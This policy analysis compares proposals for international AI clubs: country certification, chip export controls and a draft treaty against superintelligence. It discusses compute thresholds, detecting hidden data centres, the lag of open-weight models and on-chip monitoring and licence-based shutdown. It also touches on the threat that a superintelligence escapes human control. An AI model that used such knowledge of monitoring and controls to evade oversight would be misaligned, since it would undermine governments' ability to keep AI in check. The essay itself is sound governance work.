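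*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by making its AI developers meet agreed minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The plan does not cover AI that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services.

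Certification could also require a country to enforce these bans. In most clubs a member can save money by quietly trading with outsiders, but here it would risk losing its own certificate. Members would therefore have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the bans, whereas they usually have to coordinate to enforce them. This would work only if the organisation were willing to decertify a large member, and Davis found that international organisations rarely expel members.

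*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to any state without approved safeguards. An international agency would set safeguards for training the largest AI models. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. To get the chips, an outsider would have to regulate its AI developers, follow the safeguards and track the chips it already had. Belfield would introduce this gradually, starting with a chip registry and then adding audits and on-chip security features.

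*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It contains a full draft treaty by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could escape human control. The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval above 10^22. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Within 120 days, members would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to a declared site that inspectors can monitor.

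States outside this treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres.

| | Certification of countries | Secure Chips Agreement | Treaty against superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Harms from civilian AI, from bias to threats to public safety | Unsafe or secret training of the largest models | A superintelligence built anywhere |
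| Founders | Any group willing to start | The United States and its chipmaking allies | The United States and China |
| Penalty | Import bans, perhaps also chip bans | No state-of-the-art chips | No chips or chipmaking machines, then sanctions, then force |
| Who checks | National regulators, assessed by the organisation | National regulators and an international agency | Inspectors on site and the founders' intelligence services |
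| China | Could earn a certificate like any other country | Probably outside at first | A founder with a veto |

### Training a model and using one

Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which only a few companies can afford. Belfield thinks regulators could cover this training by watching five to ten firms. Using a finished model takes far less computing power, and once a developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

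Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of training a disastrous model. The yearly risk is just under 10%, and a club that restrains eight of them cuts it to 2%. Now suppose that a developer has published a dangerous model, and 100,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The risk is again just under 10%, but to cut it to 2% the club would have to restrain 80,000 people instead of eight developers.

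The coverage a club needs therefore depends on the danger. Certification could reduce ordinary harms, such as biased hiring software, even if a few countries stayed outside. To prevent misuse of a dangerous model, the club has to stop every developer that could train an equivalent model from publishing the weights. Scher and colleagues fear that a superintelligence could escape control even if nobody released it, so they want to cover every large training site in the world. Trager and colleagues' plan exempts military AI, which would be a serious gap for that danger.

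### Founding a club with or without China

Belfield's club needs only the countries that dominate the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They already cooperate on export controls, so they could start without China.

As a non-member, China would have little to fear from a cutoff of chips, because it mostly cannot buy them now. An offer to restore supplies would be more persuasive, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for the Chinese market. To accept, China would have to open its data centres to an agency founded by its rivals, and trust those rivals to keep selling if it complied. It would probably want chips delivered in stages as inspections went ahead, so that neither side had to trust the other for long. If it refused, its companies could go on publishing powerful models.

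With China as a founder, the club would include the two countries with most of the world's AI computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that if both stopped but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other governments to join once these two agree.

Joining would be a large sacrifice for both countries, since the United States would give up its lead and China would give up trying to overtake it. Neither could force the other to join, because a threat to bomb the data centres of a nuclear power is hard to believe. Both would therefore have to see superintelligence as a danger to themselves, whichever of them built it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025.

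Both founders would have a veto, so either could block a surprise inspection of a suspicious site of its own. The draft partly makes up for this by providing for permanent inspectors at declared sites and letting each country rely on its own intelligence.

### What the penalties would cost

Most countries have no company that trains leading models, so they would lose little by obeying a safety rule, and a mild penalty might be enough to make them comply. The United States and China would probably resist even a severe penalty. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could also monitor firms on behalf of governments that lack the expertise.

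An import ban can be expensive for a non-member. Suppose a country sells the members goods worth 10% of its output and would have to sell them elsewhere for 20% less. A ban on all these goods would cost it 2% of output, while a 5% tariff would cost it at most 0.5%. If only a tenth of the goods contained uncertified AI, and only those were banned, the loss would be 0.2%. As companies use AI for more of their work, the ban would cover more goods and cost both the country and the members more.

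Customs officers would struggle to enforce a ban on goods made using uncertified AI models, because they cannot tell by inspecting a car whether an engineer used such a model to design its brakes. The ozone treaty's members gave up on a similar ban for the same reason. An AI club could rely on sellers' declarations, which made cheating easy under the oil price cap, or ban all goods from uncertified countries. A ban on all goods would be simpler to enforce but harder to defend under trade law, since most of the goods would have little to do with the danger.

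Withholding chips puts the most pressure on countries that want to build large data centres, and these countries are also the most likely to train dangerous models. The penalty grows over time because older chips soon become uncompetitive. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent the penalty, since both import many chips and had no effective regulation of advanced AI when he wrote. But withholding chips does nothing to a country whose people only want to run models that others have published.

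The treaty against superintelligence has no fixed penalty, because members would escalate until the dangerous work stopped. Members promise not to treat such action against one another as aggression, but non-members have not. A founder might also attack by mistake or for commercial reasons. An independent panel would judge attacks better than the two founders, who would review each one afterwards. Their council decides by consensus, so a founder could apparently veto a finding against itself.

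### Finding hidden data centres

Scher and colleagues believe that a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand. Intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. The authors are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Developers can train impressive models at sites that fall within the uncertain range. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model of January 2026. On Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about how efficiently chips run, about 750 H100s could perform that many in 90 days. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies sets its threshold at roughly 760 H100s, so a customer just below it could in principle repeat the training run every three months.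 Moonshot would also have needed computing power for experiments, so a secret project starting from nothing would need more chips or more time.

The treaty's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored groups of chips is much safer. A group that size would take two years to reach the banned level of 10^24 operations. However, Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about five H100s after one year and fewer than two after two years. This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips.

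### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag of open-weight models shows how long a new ability stays under its developers' control when no club intervenes. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight one. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open-weight model appears.

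Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI once estimated the average at three months, and later at four months for the period since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only computer attack and defence skills. *How far behind are open models?* found a larger gap on tests with secret questions, perhaps because some developers tune their models to the public tests.

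| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| General ability on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Secret tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The lag may not shrink steadily. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, predicted that open models would have caught up by the day Raschka found them 93 days behind. Mozilla's figures also suggest convergence, since the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but Dborin's failed prediction is a reason to doubt such forecasts.

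### How much time a club could buy

Suppose that a club cuts the computing power of every developer that publishes weights to 1/r of what it would otherwise have used. These developers then have to wait until better methods make up for the loss. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, and L is the present lag in years, the ability becomes available for anyone to download after

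L + ln r / ln 3

years. Halving their computing power makes r equal to 2 and adds 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. The table starts from the lag of 93 days and then halves it. The last column keeps the 93 days but supposes that methods improve faster, so that the computing needed falls to a tenth each year.

| Cut in computing power | Lag of 93 days | Lag halved | Faster progress in methods |
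|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 28 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| 99% | 53 months | 52 months | 27 months |

Halving the lag takes about six weeks off every result. Six weeks is half the available time if the club does nothing, but hardly matters if the club cuts computing power by 90%. The speed at which methods improve matters much more than the lag.

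That speed may well be closer to the last column. Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a score of 148, compared with 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Yet it estimates that training GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power. At the slower rate, methods would have improved by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI calls its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative and the uncertainty in the scores is larger than the gap between them. Moonshot may also have saved effort by learning from the published methods and outputs of stronger models, but a club has to plan for developers who can do this.

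A club without China would probably be near the top of the table. Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and Huawei will make chips equivalent to another 880,000 this year. Ending all the rentals might cut Chinese companies' computing power by about half, or by less if we count older chips in China. On these assumptions, the club would gain four to eight months.

The club would gain even less if its own companies kept publishing weights. Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the best closed models on 3 December. If every Chinese open-weight model disappeared, the lag between open-weight and closed models would grow from 93 days to 177, a gain of only 84 days. To gain more, the club would have to restrain American developers too.

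A club that includes China and binds its own companies could reach the lower rows, but its limit on computing would still lose its effect over time if training methods kept improving. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 times as many operations as Scher and colleagues would allow. If the computing needed fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could train an equally capable model within their limit after about 19 months. At the faster rate, it would take about nine months.

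### States that can choose between blocs

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which have technical skills and ties to both the United States and China. It finds that such "swing states" use three strategies: they delay commitments to keep access to both sides' technology, side with one power on some matters but not others, and help reconcile rival sets of rules.

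South Korea, Singapore and India differ in bargaining power. South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory in AI chips, so a chip club needs South Korea as a founder and may have to compensate it for lost sales to China. Singapore has data centres that foreign companies can rent, so its cooperation is valuable for checking customers. India is a large market that both blocs want. The club should offer all three the same terms, so that none of them holds out for a better deal.

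Swing states could also help to check compliance. Tran argues that when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI, a capable state that both trust can audit and certify those claims. China might admit Singaporean inspectors to its data centres more readily than American inspectors. This role would give Singapore a reason to support the club beyond the fear of losing chips.

China offers such states an alternative. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its proposed design with 14 other bodies and agreements. They found that no existing organisation is both open to all sovereign states, whatever their political values, and focused on helping poorer countries develop AI. Several Western-led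 bodies, such as the Global Partnership on AI, select members by shared values and concentrate on rights and safety. As of June 2026, it was still undecided who would pay for the Chinese organisation and how it would make decisions.

The organisation as planned has no penalty for staying out, so it is closer to the voluntary clubs that Buchanan described. It could still weaken a club that does penalise outsiders, by making it easier for states to stay out of that club. Chinese developers can already offer poorer countries good models to use, but much less help with training, because they are short of chips themselves. The organisation would therefore undermine a club's control over the use of AI more than its control over training.

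A country could join both organisations, and a safety club would be wise to allow this. If the club required members to share Western political values or to shun the Chinese body, it would exclude many states that could easily meet its safety standards and give them more reason to help China build a rival supply of chips.

### How long control over chips could last

Belfield argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear supplies. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The best AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so controls would not affect phones and laptops. By 2030 the largest training run might need so many chips (tens of millions of H100-equivalents) and so much electricity (five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power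 plants produce) that nobody could hide it.

Chips also allow kinds of remote monitoring and control that uranium does not. A server could send a chip a coded question and time the reply, which would take longer if smugglers had moved the chip to another continent. Manufacturers could also design chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence. These features would have to withstand determined tampering, and Scher and colleagues expect it to take another two to five years to develop versions that can.

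The opposing argument is that controlling chips will matter less as developers learn to do without them. Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress. A few researchers with common hardware might find the next such method. Inspectors might keep track of most of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies, but they could hardly watch the 70,000 people who attend the leading conferences or detect ideas those people kept to themselves.

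Rivalry and business interests add to the problem. Each government will suspect that the other is hiding chips, and each has companies that profit from selling chips or publishing models. In the summer of 2026 the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI. Mozilla points to useful small models, such as one that diagnoses diseased cassava plants on a farmer's phone. A club could exempt those and restrict only the release of models with dangerous abilities. But the decision makes the United States less likely to accept even that limit soon, and without it the club could gain only the 84 days calculated above.

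Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different kinds of danger. The largest training runs will probably keep needing vast numbers of chips, so a club could keep control of the most capable models for years. But the skill needed to make a pathogen does not rise as the best models improve. Once a model with that skill can be trained in a small data centre, control over chips no longer prevents people from training it. A superintelligence might eventually become cheap enough to build that chip controls could not prevent it either. Belfield accepts that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms or scattered training sites removed the need for large data centres.

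The delay is most useful where defenders can act quickly. If developers let software companies use a new model before its release, three months may be enough to find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would exploit. Developing a vaccine against an engineered virus would take much longer. To protect against that danger, a club would need the longer delays in the lower half of the table, which require both China's membership and limits on what companies in member states publish.
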